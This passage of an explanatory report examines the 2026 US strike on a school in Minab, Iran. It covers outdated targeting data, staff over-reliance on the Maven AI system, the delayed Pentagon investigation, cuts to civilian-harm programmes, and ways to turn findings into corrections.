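Several accounts of the cause also agree that the American data were out of date. Central Command officers built the coordinates from old information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report that Human Rights Watch relayed. Satellite images show that the school had separate walls and entrances by 2017. An analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. An American official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school.

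A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September, calling the strike a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, had failed to verify it adequately, and had acted recklessly in the face of a substantial risk. The mission had written to Washington three times without a reply, according to Shalev, so it had to judge the Americans' state of mind without their answers. The 2019 note proves that one analyst saw the changes, but not that anyone who approved the strike had read the note. Even if they hadn't, the building's painted walls and football pitch make their failure to look hard to defend.

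### What is known about AI's role in Minab

The school's old classification went into the Maven Smart System with those of other possible targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale information, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

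Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that his sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list over many years and missed the changes to the building. The base was a fixed target, while the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving ones. His sources said that reviewers normally recheck each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for software to compare old and new images. Nobody has established whether they asked for this comparison at Minab. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

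These accounts are compatible. People entered or kept the wrong classification, the software passed it on, and other people may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the entry was correct. That would be an omission error in the simulator experiments described earlier. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry than Albergotti's, who spoke less than three weeks after the strike, but officials may also find it convenient to blame a program. It remains unknown whether a model scored or ranked the school, whether a language model summarised any document about it, and what the approving officer saw.

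After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This is the clearest reported software change to result from the strike, and it came before any public finding. No published test measures how many bad entries the function misses, or whether reviewers check less carefully because of it.

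In March, Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to investigate. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, acknowledged on 19 May that the inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile, according to Shalev, but President Trump said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold it until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The military also delayed a related intelligence review, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

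The Pentagon had still not given a cause by 22 November, according to 72news.ru, a Russian site relaying The Atlantic. The House committee's defence bill would require the department to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has similar language. Congress had passed neither by mid-November, and Legal 500 considered the bill's future uncertain. The House clause also has a weakness, because the 30 days wouldn't begin while the Pentagon calls the investigation "ongoing".

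### How reports of civilian harm reach a military

A military's own staff are usually the first to assess a strike, using crews' reports and video. This evidence is quick to obtain but often poor, because an overhead camera can't show who was inside a building. Outside groups add interviews, names, photographs and satellite images. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) draws on an interview with a resident and compares official statements about the time of the strike. These groups' reports need times and coordinates, because military staff check each allegation against the strike log and may dismiss any they can't match.

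Relatives can also ask for compensation. American law on foreign claims doesn't cover combat, so payments for such deaths are normally voluntary. ProPublica reports that the United States offered $6,000 to families of the dead after an American gunship mistook a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban target and destroyed it in 2015. Claims could be excellent feedback, because a family knows who lived in a house and what they did there. But the payments are small and slow to arrive, and a family in Iran has no American office to apply to.

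Official counts of civilian deaths are usually far below independent ones. The American-led coalition against Islamic State acknowledged killing about 1,400 civilians in Iraq and Syria, while Airwars' minimum estimate for the same campaign is above 8,000. The coalition counted a death only if its staff judged it more likely than not that a coalition strike had caused it, and they seldom visited the site. Independent groups can overcount, for instance by blaming the wrong air force or counting a fighter as a civilian, but those errors would have to be enormous to explain a gap this large.

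Attitudes also affect whether mistakes are corrected. Wes Bryant, who assessed civilian harm for the Pentagon, told ProPublica that every command's "initial gut response" is to deny that it killed civilians. A RAND study of the battle for Raqqa, Syria, found that leaders too often dismissed reports of civilian casualties and too rarely learned from strikes that went wrong.

### The action plan of 2022 and its reduction

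The Kabul strike and a New York Times series on civilian deaths led the Pentagon to adopt its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response action plan in August 2022. The plan called for measures against misidentification and cognitive bias, as Said had recommended, and for standard reporting of civilian harm across the department. About 200 people worked on it, according to ProPublica. Their job was to map where civilians were before an operation, check no-strike lists, examine reports of harm afterwards and put the lessons into training.

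Some evidence suggests that this worked. According to Bryant's notes, Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered thorough reviews of past wrongful strikes and used the findings to require changes. ProPublica does not specify the changes, so outsiders can't judge their effect. Critics of the programme argued that the law of war and targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate.

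The Trump administration cut about 90% of the programme in 2025. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though the command restored a few posts for the Iran campaign. Bryant lost his job and has since criticised the administration's defence policies, but officials gave Bloomberg similar figures. No member of a civilian harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A review was not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

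Bryant told the Associated Press that the cuts also stopped the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the programme's main office, from updating no-strike lists. But he added that people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date. The analyst's note about Minab remained outside the targeting database throughout the years the programme was fully staffed. Restoring the posts might therefore not be enough unless somebody also has the job of connecting the databases.

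The April 2026 revision of the joint targeting publication added text on civilian harm. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg, in a report that NDTV carried, that the revision came from a "multi-year process" drawing on exercises and wargames, among other things, so much of the work probably predates Minab. The new text may give planners better instructions, but many of the specialists who would have helped carry them out are gone.

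### Why findings rarely become labels

Delay is one reason. By 22 November, 267 days had passed since the Minab strike. A team that releases software every 90 days would have issued two new versions and almost finished a third. If the strike had exposed a fault in a detector, engineers waiting for the report would have kept training it on the wrong label.

Secrecy also keeps findings from the people who could use them. Investigators have reasons to restrict a full report, which may contain intelligence sources, officers' names and legal advice, but engineers need much less. One line stating that the building at certain coordinates had been a school since about 2017 would correct the entry, and investigators could release that line within days, while they were still determining who was at fault.

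A military may have no label to release when the facts of a strike remain in dispute. The UN mission also blamed the United States for a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd on the same day, but Central Command denied launching any strikes into that city. While the case is unresolved, it would stay out of any training data, so a military can keep a mistake out of its records by denying it.

Even an undisputed finding may not show what to change. An engineer cannot tell from a finding of "over-reliance on AI" which software version staff used, what it displayed or which dataset supplied the old classification. Investigators need logs to answer these questions, and they have to request them before they are routinely deleted. The incident programme in the House's defence bill could help if each report had to include the software version and the source of the data.

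### Corrections without retraining

A force can act on many findings without retraining a model. The Patriot's broad classification criteria were rules that people had written, so engineers could tighten them directly. In Minab, according to officials' statements so far, the basic error was an old database entry, which retraining an image detector would not correct.

Central Command could add the Minab school to the no-strike list and look for similar mistakes. The Associated Press reports that more than 30 Iranian schools have the same name and were founded largely for the children of families close to the Revolutionary Guard or other state institutions. If each check took 15 minutes, an analyst could check 30 of them against the target list in seven and a half hours. The command could also suspend a target whenever an analyst writes a note about a change in its use, until somebody resolves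 the note.

Targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that software could compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a person to review. If it flagged 400 targets on a list of 10,000, reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 100 hours. Public maps contain errors, and an enemy might label a barracks as a school, so a flag should prompt a closer look, not automatic removal of the target. Testers could first try the software on sites whose actual use is known, including some schools that the target list wrongly describes.

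Doctrine and training can change in the same way. A new rule could require planners to compare recent images with old ones before they approve a strike on any building next to a military base. Instructors could use the Minab file to teach staff that if Maven reports nothing about a target, that is not evidence that anyone has checked it. These changes would also cover targets that no detector scored.

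### Causes and error rates

Investigations can establish how a particular mistake happened, and the Patriot and Kabul inquiries did this fairly well. Investigations can't supply an error rate, because somebody chooses which strikes to investigate. If Minab were the only confirmed mistake among the first day's roughly 1,000 targets, the error rate would be at least 0.1% and possibly many times higher.

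*The Uncounted* (2017) came closer to measuring a rate. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq instead of relying on cases the coalition had already acknowledged. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed a civilian, while the coalition's own figures implied about one in 157. The one-in-five figure does not measure how often the coalition chose the wrong target, because the sample came from only part of the country and a strike on a real militant can also kill his neighbour. To measure that, investigators would have to visit a random sample of sites and find out what each building had been used for and who was in it.
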